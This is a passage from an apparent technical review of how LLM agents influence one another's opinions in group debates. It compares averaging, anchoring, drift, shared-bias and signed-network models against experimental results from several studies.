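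The one-neighbour gain even ranked the models in the wrong order for groups that exchange written arguments. Yang measured how far a written group discussion pulled each model, then ran discussions among six agents. Claude and GPT-5.5 had group pulls of about 0.2, and their discussions ended with average opinion spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points. DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen had pulls of 0.01 or less, and the spreads within their groups stayed at 59 to 76 points, even though DeepSeek had the highest one-neighbour gain.

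Across 16 models, a stronger group pull was associated with a smaller final spread (correlation -0.70). The lowest pull Yang reports is -0.10, for Llama 3.1 70B, which would be a weak negative response to a group. But a group can stay divided without a negative response, since a pull near zero is enough.

These results are also a problem for signed-network models. Both the opposing and the repelling rule add up the effects of an agent's neighbours, so a model that moves towards one written argument should also move towards several that agree. But DeepSeek moved 0.27 of a unit in response to one neighbour and hardly at all in response to a group. An experimenter therefore cannot forecast a debate by measuring each link separately and combining the results.

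### Moves away from a peer in smaller models

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* seems to contradict Yang, because it reports "active repulsion" in all eight models it tests. These are open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so they are far smaller than the leading models.

In each exchange, the model first read a claim, such as "Octopuses have three hearts." The chat history then showed a confidence level, from 5% to 95%, as if it were the model's own earlier answer. After reading another participant's estimate, the model gave an updated confidence. The experiment combined seven earlier answers with seven estimates, four wordings and 45 claims. Including control exchanges with no peer message, the total was 73,080 exchanges. Calculating each answer from the probabilities that the model gave to all two-digit numbers removed the randomness of sampled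 text.

The study measures influence by the realised weight, the share of the distance to the peer that the model covers:

realised weight = (new view − old view) / (peer's view − old view)

If a model at 0.50 meets a peer at 0.80 and moves to 0.56, the weight is 0.2. If it moves to 0.44 instead, the weight is -0.2, which no averaging rule can produce. The study calculated these weights only where the two views differed by at least 0.30, because dividing by a small difference makes the weight unstable. It also counted the updates that landed outside the range between the two views, either by moving away from the peer or by overshooting it. A stricter count included only those that moved in the opposite direction to the model's drift in the control exchanges.

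| Model | Moved away from peer | Left the hull | Left the hull, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 21.9% | 68.3% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.6% | 46.9% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.1% | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.5% | 38.1% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.2% | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.2% | 38.0% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 41.4% | 3.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 35.2% | 8.5% |

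Model size does not explain the conflict with Yang. The largest model in this set moved away most often. Yang also tested eleven open models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found one-neighbour gains between 0.25 and 0.34. These two models therefore responded positively on average in Yang's study but moved away from the peer many times in the other. The form of the message does not explain the conflict either, because both measurements used numbers.

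### Drift that looks like repulsion

An average weight can be positive even if some responses are negative. If a model closes 30% of the gap to its neighbour in four out of five exchanges and moves away by 30% of the gap in the fifth, its average weight is 0.18, the same as GPT-5.5's gain. The two studies also treat drift differently. A constant drift raises or lowers Yang's whole line without changing its slope, but in the other study it contributes to every realised weight.

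Suppose a model starts at 0.50 and would fall to 0.40 if asked to reconsider without a peer. Suppose also that a peer pulls it by 0.2 for each unit of distance between the peer's view and 0.50:

| Peer's view | Model's new view | Realised weight | Difference from answer without a peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.42 | -0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.53 | -0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 | -0.13 | +0.06 |
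| 0.95 | 0.49 | -0.02 | +0.09 |

Two of the four realised weights are negative, even though every peer pulled the model toward itself. Only the last column shows the peer's effect, and the study does not apply this correction to its share of moves away.

Its other figures give a rough idea of how much drift matters. Any move away from the peer leaves the hull. Gemma 2 9B made about 1,220 such moves, but only about 430 escapes of any kind under the strict count. Drift could therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the moves or more. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives more than half. For most of the other models, the published figures do not show what share of the moves was due to drift. The strict escapes are the best evidence that some responses really are irregular, especially in the smallest model.

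A built-in leaning can have a large effect. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* fitted models to whole conversations, and the weights on this leaning were mostly between 0.17 and 0.37.

Drift may also explain much of the apparent repulsion in *A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication*. In its basic version, 31.0% of interactions moved an agent away from its partner's view of vaccination, or 38.6% when agents remembered earlier conversations. But the average opinion also rose from about zero to 0.39 on a scale from -1 to 1, partly because the program set every vaccinated agent's opinion to 1. An agent that already favours vaccination, talks to a sceptic and then drifts further in favour would count as repelled. The study reports no runs without partners, which could show how much agents drift on their own. On average, agents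 moved towards their partners, with a correlation of 0.47 between the difference in views and the change in opinion. If partners had no effect, as many as half of the changes could still be away from the partner's view.

### What drift does to a large group

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* also placed 12 live agents in networks of four shapes for eight rounds. Depending on the model, the range of opinions widened in 5.9% to 25.6% of rounds, which never happens under averaging. Network shape changed final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while the choice of model changed it by up to 0.82.

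Live models would have cost too much for groups of 10,000, so the study simulated the agents from its table of measured responses, interpolating between the measured values. Each agent met one random neighbour per round for 30 rounds. Groups based on the two smallest models became confident in false claims, and they ended up at the same point whether their average confidence started at 0.3 or 0.7. Groups also became confident in false claims in 83% of the runs based on Qwen2.5 7B and 88% of those based on Gemma 3 4B. Runs based on the other four models rejected the false claims. Live groups of 12 agents gave similar results, with a final confidence in false claims of 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.14 for Llama 3.1 8B.

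The wording of messages strongly affected the results even when the numbers, the network and the order of meetings stayed the same. With Qwen2.5 3B, the average final confidence was 0.45 when peers stated only an estimate, 0.30 when they said they were certain and 0.61 when they said they were guessing. Small differences in each exchange added up over the 30 rounds.

The study emphasises that connectivity, which measures how tightly a network holds together, explained none of the variation in the final average. This is weak evidence against classical theory, because the DeGroot rule also ends at the starting average in any connected network when agents' influence is balanced, and connectivity affects only how fast it gets there. The stronger evidence is that the final average often did not follow the starting one. The simulations also provide little evidence about signed networks, because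 they varied who met whom and never instructed any agent to oppose a neighbour. The title's conclusion therefore does not extend to the pattern of support and criticism.

Some runs included stubborn agents that stayed at 0.95. Under the DeGroot rule, they would eventually bring every agent they could reach, directly or through others, to 0.95. In the simulations, raising their share to 10% moved the final average by at most 0.15, but cut the percentage of runs that reached consensus from 100% to 0% for Llama and from 90.7% to 25.9% for Gemma 2.

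Part of this fall may come from defining consensus as a standard deviation below 0.12. Suppose a tenth of the agents are stubborn and stay at 0.95, while the rest agree exactly on another value. If the calculation includes the stubborn agents, the standard deviation is 0.3 times the distance between the two values, so the group fails the test whenever the others agree on a value below 0.55. A group can therefore fail even if the other agents did not disagree or push one another away.

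### Answers that change by chance

On multiple-choice questions, a model may change its answer simply because someone asks again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions:

- With no information about the other copies, 37.0% of answers changed.
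- With the other copies' answers, 46.9% changed.
- With their answers and reasoning, 50.6% changed.

More than half of the answers that changed after a model saw only its peers' choices also changed when it saw nothing from its peers, though not always to the same option. Of the answers that were stable without peers, 29.3% switched to a peer's choice when the model saw those choices. Counting every change as peer influence would therefore greatly overstate that influence.

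How often a model changes its answers without peers depends on the model and the instruction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. When Qwen3-Plus could see its peers' choices, its rate fell to 47.8%. In a separate test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

If criticism pushed models apart, a model might switch to an option that none of its peers had chosen. GPT-4o did this in 295 of its 2,436 answer changes (12%) when it saw only its peers' choices. When it also read their reasoning, it did so 38 times, or in about 1% of its changes in that condition. Random changes could explain even these cases, so the experiment gives little sign of repulsion.

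Reading a peer's response still does more than prompt a second attempt. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had models answer immediately after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in a debate, this immediate answer already matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered without peers. Two other open models showed smaller differences in the same direction. Batra and colleagues also found that a peer's reasoning had more influence than its answer alone, so experiments that exchange only numbers may miss much of what happens in a debate.

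### How models respond to disagreement

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to distinguishing the opposing rule from the repelling rule. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had picked the same answer or the other one. They had invented this other model, so they could control its answer. In a third condition, the message gave no answer, as a baseline.

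Kumaran and colleagues found that an advisor's agreement raised a model's confidence in its first answer and disagreement lowered it. The opposing rule predicts that agreement lowers confidence, and the repelling rule predicts that disagreement raises it, so the results contradict both. Disagreement had the larger effect, lowering confidence by more than the advisor's stated accuracy justified. They found this oversensitivity to opposing advice in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. In these models, criticism seems to act as an unusually strong positive link.

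### Cues that backfire

Some cues push a model away from the option they favour. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five families on three sets of choices. In one set, a model had to decide which of two groups of people to save. The researchers asked each question without a cue, with a cue in favour of one option, and with a matching cue in favour of the other. A typical cue was a statement that people in a recent survey had preferred to save one of the groups.

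In the choices about whom to save, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue, as did 10.5% in a test of social bias. GPT-5.2 without reasoning accounted for many of these, as about three-quarters of its significant effects in both tests went against the cue. DeepSeek V3.2 almost never did so.

Blandfort and colleagues tested every cue against the same question without one, so drift cannot explain these results. When they repeated the questions without cues, the average change was 1 to 3 percentage points, compared with 12 to 18 when they added a cue.

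But these reversals do not behave like a negative link, because a signed network gives each pair of agents one sign, while the direction of the models' responses depended on the subject and the kind of pressure. In a third set of choices, about everyday moral dilemmas, only 0.2% of significant effects went against the cue. Claims about surveys and weak evidence backfired most often, while examples of earlier choices and role-play seldom did. Where models wrote out their reasoning, those that resisted often described the cue as unfair or discriminatory. Most of the cues were single sentences, with no opponent or argument, so the results may not carry over to a debate.

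### Telling a model to oppose another

An instruction to criticise could create a negative link by moving the critic's view away from the author's, or the author's view away from the critic's. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) provides evidence on both possibilities.

Groups of two or three models discussed 50 survey questions about political and social issues. The models included three versions of GPT-5.6 and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each reply, a model received a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. The hostile instruction was to test the other position and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason. Along with its reply, the model reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey answer it now chose. The other models saw only the reply.

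Models instructed to be hostile wrote far more critical replies than those instructed to be friendly, but they usually kept their own answers. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. A separate model that judged the replies without seeing the instructions largely confirmed this difference. But in debates between two models, only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns changed the speaker's own answer. About a third of the turns were hostile, so even if all the changes had happened in hostile turns, the critic would have kept its answer in roughly five out of six of them.

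A hostile tone is weaker than an order to take the other side, so Qian also reran 300 exchanges with such an order. One model received a private instruction to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering. All of its replies then reported disagreement, whereas about half of the corresponding replies in the original debates had reported strong agreement. Qian then measured how the model that received the criticism responded:

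| Response of the criticised model | Original debate | Ordered opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Replies reporting mild disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Replies with a changed answer | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Change in probability of its earlier answer, Qwen3.8-27B | +4.8 points | -2.5 points |
| Change in probability of its earlier answer, Inkling | +0.9 points | -3.9 points |

If criticism pushed models away from the critic, it should have made them more committed to their earlier answers. But both open models became slightly less committed after a critic was instructed to oppose them. They also rated their own earlier statements lower after criticism than after neutral filler text of about the same length. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen3.8-27B's rating was 6.76 after the filler and 5.54 after the criticism. The difference was smaller for Inkling, whose ratings were 6.99 and 6.79.

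These effects are small, and the probabilities come from only 50 cases per model. In the main debates, both models usually gave their chosen answer a probability above 90%, so criticism could not raise it much. The ordered-opposition experiment reports changes only for the model that received the criticism, so it does not show whether an order to take the other side, unlike a hostile tone, changes the critic's own answer.

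## First answers and built-in leanings as rival explanations

If criticism seldom pushes AI models apart, debates that stay divided need another explanation. An obvious candidate is an anchor, a fixed value that keeps pulling an agent back. This may be the agent's own first answer or a leaning from its training. Either kind of anchor can produce outcomes that look like those of a signed network, and several research groups have fitted one or both kinds to recorded AI discussions.

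### Averaging with a pull back to the first answer

In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model that adds a pull towards each agent's first opinion to the DeGroot rule. In its simplest form,

x(t+1) = γ W x(t) + (1 − γ) x(0)

The opinions of an agent's neighbours have weight γ, and its own first opinion has weight 1 − γ. If γ is 1, this is ordinary averaging. If γ is smaller, the group settles at

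x* = (1 − γ)(I − γW)⁻¹ x(0)

where I is the table that leaves every state unchanged. Written out as a series, this is

x* = (1 − γ)[x(0) + γWx(0) + γ²W²x(0) + …]

Each agent therefore ends at a weighted average of the first opinions, and an opinion counts for less the more steps it takes to reach that agent. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so no final opinion falls outside the convex hull of the first opinions.

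Suppose two agents start at +1 and -1 and each reads only the other. By symmetry they end at a and -a, where a = −γa + (1 − γ). Solving for a gives

a = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

With the lowest and highest coupling gains that Yang measured, the first agent moves as follows, and the second always holds the exact opposite:

| γ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
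| 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The pair ends in bipartite consensus although both links are positive. A split between exact opposites is therefore no proof of opposition.

The symmetry comes entirely from the starting opinions. Any such pair keeps its average and only the gap shrinks, so two agents who start on the same side stay there. In the earlier example, two teams of two started at 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and -0.6. If each agent trusts the other three equally and γ is 0.43, they end at 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and -0.20. The opposing rule took them to 0.40, 0.40, -0.40 and -0.40, so the sign of Agent 3's final opinion shows which rule is at work.

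The split also requires the pull to last, because, as Yang points out, any connected group eventually agrees if its agents hold on to their latest opinion instead of their first. Live agents did not quite follow the equation. On a ring, Claude groups ended with a spread of 6.9 points on the 0 to 100 scale and DeepSeek groups with 4.9, as expected given Claude's lower gain. When everyone read everyone else, the order reversed, with spreads of 0.2 for Claude and 3.6 for DeepSeek. With γ at 0.15, the equation allows a final spread of 0.2 only if the agents started within about 0.3 points of one another.

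### Fits to groups of five

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model discuss "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. They chose a fictional subject so that the model would have little prior opinion, and assigned each copy a stance from strongly positive to strongly negative. A separate program scored the tone of each message.

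In half of the experiment, the prompt showed each agent its own previous message and those of the others, as the DeGroot rule requires. In the other half, it also showed the agent's first opinion. The DeGroot fits had residuals (the movement left unexplained) between 0.009 for DeepSeek V3 and 1.10 for Mistral Large. The Friedkin-Johnsen fits had larger residuals for all five models, from 0.11 to 1.65. The two equations were fitted to different discussions. On the same data, the Friedkin-Johnsen model could not have fitted worse, because the DeGroot rule is a special case of it.

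Even when the agents could see the first opinion, they gave it little weight, from 2% on average for Mistral Large to 18% for GPT-4o mini. The small residuals are also weak evidence, because a DeGroot fit uses 20 free weights to fit about 95 changes of opinion.

In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), Bause, Niederle and colleagues fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to groups of five copies of GPT-5.4 Mini or Qwen2.5. The copies answered multiple-choice questions on exam knowledge, social bias and common sense, and read one another's answers for five rounds. The fitted probabilities were typically off by 4 to 5 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.00198). The set-up came from *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), which also fitted the model to early rounds and used it to predict later ones.

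But the fitted weights varied widely from one question to the next. A group of five has 25 free parameters, and a forecast would need them before the debate starts. Bause and colleagues found that an agent's confidence, especially relative to the others, best predicted its influence. In one example, the most confident agent converted a majority that disagreed with it, much as Agent 3 did in the cube debate. A classifier trained on confidence and similar measures judged whether an agent would become the most influential with 90% accuracy, but always answering "no" would be 80% accurate in a group of five.

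Bause and colleagues also found that their groups kept reaching full agreement, which they call unexpected under the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Full agreement can happen only if the pull towards first answers is weak or absent. The model can explain a lasting split, but in both studies most agents moved too freely from their first answers for it to produce a large one.

### Answers beyond every starting view

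Neither averaging nor a pull towards first answers can make an agent more confident than the most confident agent was at the start. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested this limit with three agents in a ring, each reading one neighbour. The agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, choosing from 42 options and stating probabilities. They then revised their answers for five rounds. Pokharel and Dantu ran 30 discussions with each of three open models.

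In one discussion about COVID, three copies of Llama 3.1 70B began with nearly identical beliefs, and their probability for the correct diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93. Repulsion can also move agents outside the convex hull of their initial beliefs, but it depends on disagreement, and these agents had almost none, so a shared leaning is the more plausible cause.

Pokharel and Dantu therefore replaced the first answer with a hidden anchor, a value that they estimated from the discussions themselves. They judged each equation by R², the share of the variation in round-to-round changes that it explains. An R² below zero means that the equation predicts worse than the average change does. To test whether the estimates carried over, they fitted the equation to two discussions of a case and predicted a third:

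| Model | First-answer anchor, new discussion | Hidden anchor, fitted discussions | Hidden anchor, new discussion | Runs leaving the hull by over 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 77% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.12 | 0.61 | -0.94 | 27% |

The hidden anchor fits the existing data very well for all three models, but it clearly beats the alternatives at predicting new data only for Llama. In all three, the estimated pull closed roughly a third of the distance to the anchor each round, but only Llama's anchors lay far from the starting answers. An anchor also need not be correct. Llama groups moved the most, yet they favoured the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

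For gpt-oss, plain averaging was the best of the three equations, but it explained only 13% of the changes in a new discussion.

### Agreement at the expected speed, in the wrong place

The effect of a shared leaning is clearer in larger groups. The Gemini groups that Yazici and colleagues studied converged at about the speed the DeGroot rule predicts, but the rule's predictions of their final opinions were typically off by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. It correctly predicted whether a group would end for or against only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

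Disagreement fades more slowly when λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight table, is larger. In theory, disagreement halves every ln 2/(−ln λ₂) rounds, or about every 6.6 rounds if λ₂ is 0.9. Yazici and colleagues measured halving times close to this formula across 110 discussions.

A small pull towards a shared leaning can reconcile the two results. Suppose that in every round each agent moves 3% of the way towards that leaning and otherwise averages. With λ₂ at 0.9, the halving time falls from 6.6 rounds to 5.1, which would be hard to notice in noisy data. The starting average would keep 91% of its effect after three rounds but only 9% after 80, by which point the leaning would almost entirely determine where the group ends.

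The prompts in these experiments also told agents how much weight to give their own previous opinion, 80% for some and 60% for others. When Yazici and colleagues removed these numbers, the final spread doubled from 0.083 to 0.165. The agents may therefore have matched the averaging rule partly because the prompts told them to average.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* compares eight equations on the same data. Groups of 30 copies of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control on randomly generated networks. The equations combined averaging with up to three additions: a pull towards first opinions, a pull towards a shared leaning, and extra weight on neighbours with similar views. The researchers tested each equation on discussions they had not used for fitting.

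Adding the built-in leaning cut the error in the predicted average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama and 56% to 66% for Qwen, but for Gemma the error rose slightly on climate change. Neither of the other additions helped much. An equation that ignored the neighbours gave the best predictions for several combinations of model and topic.

The weight on an agent's first opinion never exceeded 0.04 per round, although the prompts kept repeating the agent's assigned stance. This weight was largest for Llama on gun control, where the model's built-in leaning had a weight of 0.29 and a value of 0.85. With those values, two agents that started at +1 and -1 would end at about 0.87 and 0.64, both on the same side.

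Including the leaning improved predictions of the average opinion but left the error in the predicted variance about the same. A split depends on how opinions spread around the average, so this improvement gives little evidence about whether the equation could forecast one. The paper acknowledges that the fitted leaning may also include effects of the prompts and of the program that turned messages into numbers.

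### Conformity against bias

Physicists have long used similar equations to study how atoms in a magnet line up. Each atom points up or down, influenced by its neighbours, an outside field and random motion. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applies this to agents who choose between two options, +1 and -1. If m is the average choice, then apart from random variation

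m(t+1) = tanh[(λρN m(t) + h)/T]

Here N is the number of agents, ρ the fraction of the other agents that each agent sees, λ the strength of conformity and h the agents' shared bias. T is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The function tanh keeps the result between -1 and +1.

For small x, tanh x is almost equal to x, so without a bias, each round multiplies a small majority by about λρN/T. The majority fades if this number is below 1 and grows until nearly everyone agrees if it is above 1. Whether a debate crosses this threshold for a collective norm depends on the number of agents and the randomness of their answers, as well as on how conformist the agents are.

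Suppose the bias alone would make 55% of agents choose the first option (h/T = 0.1). If λρN/T is 0.5, the group settles with 60% choosing that option. If λρN/T is 2, the share rises from 55% to 93% in three rounds and settles at 98%. The threshold is less sharp in small groups because chance can shift the average choice by roughly 1/√(ρN), or about 0.3 for ten agents who all see one another.

Okawa tested this with 11 models on choices that have no right answer, such as whether to pick the letter O or I, or whether to give a task to Jane or John. Lower temperatures did turn weak biases into near-unanimous choices. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano that recommended investments showed the same pattern, tilting strongly towards US assets after one or two rounds at low temperature. The equation also closely predicted the choices of groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek, although its parameters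 were estimated only from groups of a single model. The mixed groups had weaker majorities.

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, measured conformity and bias separately. Copies of a small open model sat on a square grid, each in a state of "yes" or "no". One agent at a time learned the states of its four neighbours and answered the question "What state would you like to have?" De Nobili then fitted the equation

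log-odds of "yes" = 2(h + Jk)

where k is the number of neighbours at "yes" minus the number at "no", J is the coupling to each neighbour and h is the bias.

The bias was much larger than the coupling in all three models tested. Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest coupling, 0.35 at the lowest temperature, but its bias was about 2.8. This 8 to 1 ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because the coupling measures the effect of one neighbour and each agent has four. Even with all four neighbours at "no", the equation still gives a 94% chance of "yes". Phi-4 Mini had almost no coupling at any temperature. De Nobili calls the result "consensus by shared preference".

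The agents' preference was largely for one of the words used as labels. When De Nobili swapped the two labels, groups of Llama and Phi agents lined up in the opposite state. The prompt also gave the agents nothing to discuss, and changes to its wording could greatly alter the balance between coupling and bias. These numbers therefore shouldn't be applied to debates in which agents exchange arguments.

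If there is no bias and conformity is above the threshold, the winning side is random. *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs* studies this case with options that are about equally defensible. Agents copy one another's randomly sampled answers until one option takes over, and even a slight advantage for one option can begin to influence the result. Repeating the debate helps distinguish chance from a shared bias, since only a shared bias should favour the same option every time.

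### Did any fit allow negative weights?

Most of these fits could not have found opposition even if it had been there:

| Study | Possible values of the neighbours' influence | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Zero or positive | Low weight on first opinions |
| Yazici and colleagues | Positive, set in advance | Right speed, wrong final value |
| *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* | Zero or positive | Strong shared leaning |
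| Bause and colleagues | Zero or positive | Good fit, but new weights for each question |
| Pokharel and Dantu | Any, but one value for all agents in a run | Hidden anchor in one model of three |
| Okawa | Any, but one value per model | Negative for GPT models |
| De Nobili | Any, but one value per model and temperature | Near zero or positive |

Pokharel and Dantu define the neighbour's influence as zero or positive, but their fitting method did not enforce this. They don't report whether any estimates were negative.

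Okawa's negative values are the only hint of opposition. Taken literally, they mean that a GPT model tends to choose the option that most of the others rejected. In a group of such models, only a shared bias could produce lasting agreement. Okawa instead interprets the values as weaker conformity. The fit used only each group's average choice, so it cannot show how an individual model responded to a particular opponent.

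None of the seven gave each link its own sign, as structural balance requires. The researchers also did not assign some agents to support one another and others to oppose one another. The fits are good evidence that ordinary discussions among AI models can be described without negative links, but they do not test signed-network theory.

Limiting the weights to zero or more can also make opposition look like stubbornness. For example, if two opponents stay at +1 and -1, an equation without negative weights can fit this perfectly with each agent giving the other zero weight.

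### What a fair comparison would need

A single discussion may not be enough to tell the explanations apart, even with perfect data. In an earlier example, two opponents who started at 0.9 and 0.6 approached 0.15 and -0.15. Suppose instead that the two agents ignore each other, and each moves halfway towards a hidden anchor in every round, one at 0.15 and the other at -0.15. Their states would match those of the opponents in every round.

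Changing a starting answer separates the two cases. The table gives the limits for the same pair and for one in which the second agent starts at -0.6:

| Explanation | Start at 0.9 and 0.6 | Start at 0.9 and -0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing rule | 0.15 and -0.15 | 0.75 and -0.75 |
| Pull towards first answers, γ = 0.43 | 0.81 and 0.69 | 0.45 and -0.15 |
| Separate hidden anchors | 0.15 and -0.15 | 0.15 and -0.15 |
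| Shared leaning of 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

Researchers can set the starting answers by writing them into the chat history, as *Network Topology Does Not Matter* did. They can then change the instructions while keeping the starting answers the same. If the pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.6 is told to cooperate, averaging replaces the opposing rule and predicts agreement at 0.75, whereas the hidden-anchor explanation predicts that the pair will settle where it did before.

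The competing equations should be compared on the same discussions, and at least one should allow a separate positive or negative weight for each link. Adding parameters will always improve the fit to old data, so the equations can only be judged on new discussions, as the failure of the hidden anchor for gpt-oss shows. Asking each model to reconsider alone would independently estimate its leaning. The forecasts should also include which models end up in each camp, because an equation can predict the average well and still miss a split.

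How models turn opinions into text also needs to be checked. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how a stance changes when a model expresses it in words. Two GPT-5.4 models exaggerated stances in both directions, Llama 4 Scout shifted all of them downwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated mainly negative ones. In groups that only averaged opinions, uneven distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus, while a pull towards first opinions kept the effect small. Without this check, a researcher could mistake the distortion for a built-in leaning. For example, two allies at 0.6 whose messages both read as 0.8 would pull each other above 0.6 and out of the convex hull, even if neither had a hidden anchor.

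## Attempts to apply signed graphs directly to AI agents

None of the equations fitted to AI discussions so far gave each link its own sign. In *Graph-Theoretic Agreement Framework for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Javed (2026) treats a message that supports another agent's reasoning as a positive link and a message that finds fault with it as a negative one. Javed studies when a group with such links will agree on a single answer. Bipartite consensus counts as a failure here, because two camps with opposite answers have not solved the problem.

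### Log-odds as the state

In this framework, an agent's state is a log-odds score. Suppose a debate turns on whether a model's next word will be "true" or "false". The score is

x = ln(P(true)/P(false))

The score is 0 if both words are equally likely, about 2.2 if "true" is nine times as likely as "false", and about -2.2 if "false" is nine times as likely. It is a natural choice for a yes-or-no claim because swapping the two words reverses the sign, so every view has an opposite. It is also easy to calculate because it is a linear function of the activations in the model's final layer.

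The rule for how scores change has a weaker basis. Javed assumes that a message shifts the reader's score in proportion to both agents' scores, but does not derive this from the model's design or measure it. In Yang's experiments, leading models moved towards hostile neighbours or stayed put, which is evidence against the assumed direction. Javed also keeps the signs fixed, although they are supposed to reflect what the messages do and a critic may come to agree.

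There is also a mistake in the rule itself. If agent j criticises agent i with strength 1, the update formula for a single agent gives

rate of change of x_i = x_j + x_i

but the matrix equation behind the theorems gives

rate of change of x_i = −(x_j + x_i)

Of the two formulas, only the matrix equation expresses the opposing rule. Under it, two mutual critics with starting scores of 0.9 and 0.6 end at 0.15 and -0.15. Under the other formula, both scores grow without limit, so the critics become ever more certain of the same claim.

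### Critique cycles die out

Javed claims that a cycle with an odd number of critical links makes a debate diverge or oscillate forever, and that such cycles are the root cause of endless debate loops and hallucinations. But the two-camp theorem implies that every score in such a group goes to zero.

The eigenvalues of the matrix, known as the signed Laplacian, show how this happens. Each eigenvalue λ belongs to a pattern of states that shrinks by a factor of e^(−λt) after time t. Divergence would require an eigenvalue with a negative real part, and endless swings would require a purely imaginary one. Three agents who all criticise one another have the eigenvalues 1, 1 and 4:

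| Pattern of states | Eigenvalue | States after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
| 1, 0, -1 | 1 | 0.37, 0, -0.37 |
| 1, -2, 1 | 1 | 0.37, -0.74, 0.37 |

Any set of starting scores is a mixture of these patterns, so all three agents end at zero. If the criticism runs only one way around the triangle, as in Javed's example, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5 ± 0.87i. The scores then swing, but each full swing is less than 3% as large as the one before.

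No other network would behave as Javed describes either. Each diagonal entry of the signed Laplacian equals the total strength of the links that influence one agent, so by Gershgorin's circle theorem every eigenvalue is either zero or has a positive real part. *Stability of Open Multi-agent Systems over Dynamic Signed Graphs* (2025) contains a similar result for unbalanced networks with mutual links, whose eigenvalues are all positive.

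In one example in Javed's appendix, a generator trusts a hostile critic, and Javed correctly concludes that both scores decay to zero. In the next, three members of a four-agent software team cooperate and the last one sends criticism back to the first. Javed expects the agents to rewrite the code forever, but by the same mathematics every score also decays to zero.

### Expertise cannot merge two camps

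Javed gives the agents different expertise weights to get a group to agree. Under the main consensus theorem, a balanced group settles on one shared answer if its two camps differ in total expertise and a single set of agents influences everyone else.

This cannot work while any criticism remains, because zero is then the only shared view on which the group can settle, as Eger proved.

As with one-way influence, unequal weights change where the camps settle, but the camps still split. If one of the two critics above has 80% of the long-run influence, they end at 0.6 and -0.6 instead of 0.15 and -0.15, so the extra expertise widens the split. Javed acknowledges in the proof that such a group ends in two camps, but asserts that unequal expertise forces the weaker camp to agree with the stronger one. The proof's formula would put this pair at 1.4 and -1.4, although the opposing rule cannot take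 either agent beyond 0.9.

Javed also proposes slightly changing the link between two connected agents with equal expertise, to remove an unwanted zero eigenvalue. But the calculated shift in that eigenvalue is proportional to (w_i − w_j)², where w_i and w_j are the agents' expertise weights, so it is zero exactly when the weights are equal. For equal weights, the change amounts to adding an ordinary positive link. If two mutual critics with links of strength 1 receive a positive link of strength 0.15, the value Javed uses, both agents' opinions go to zero and they end up undecided.

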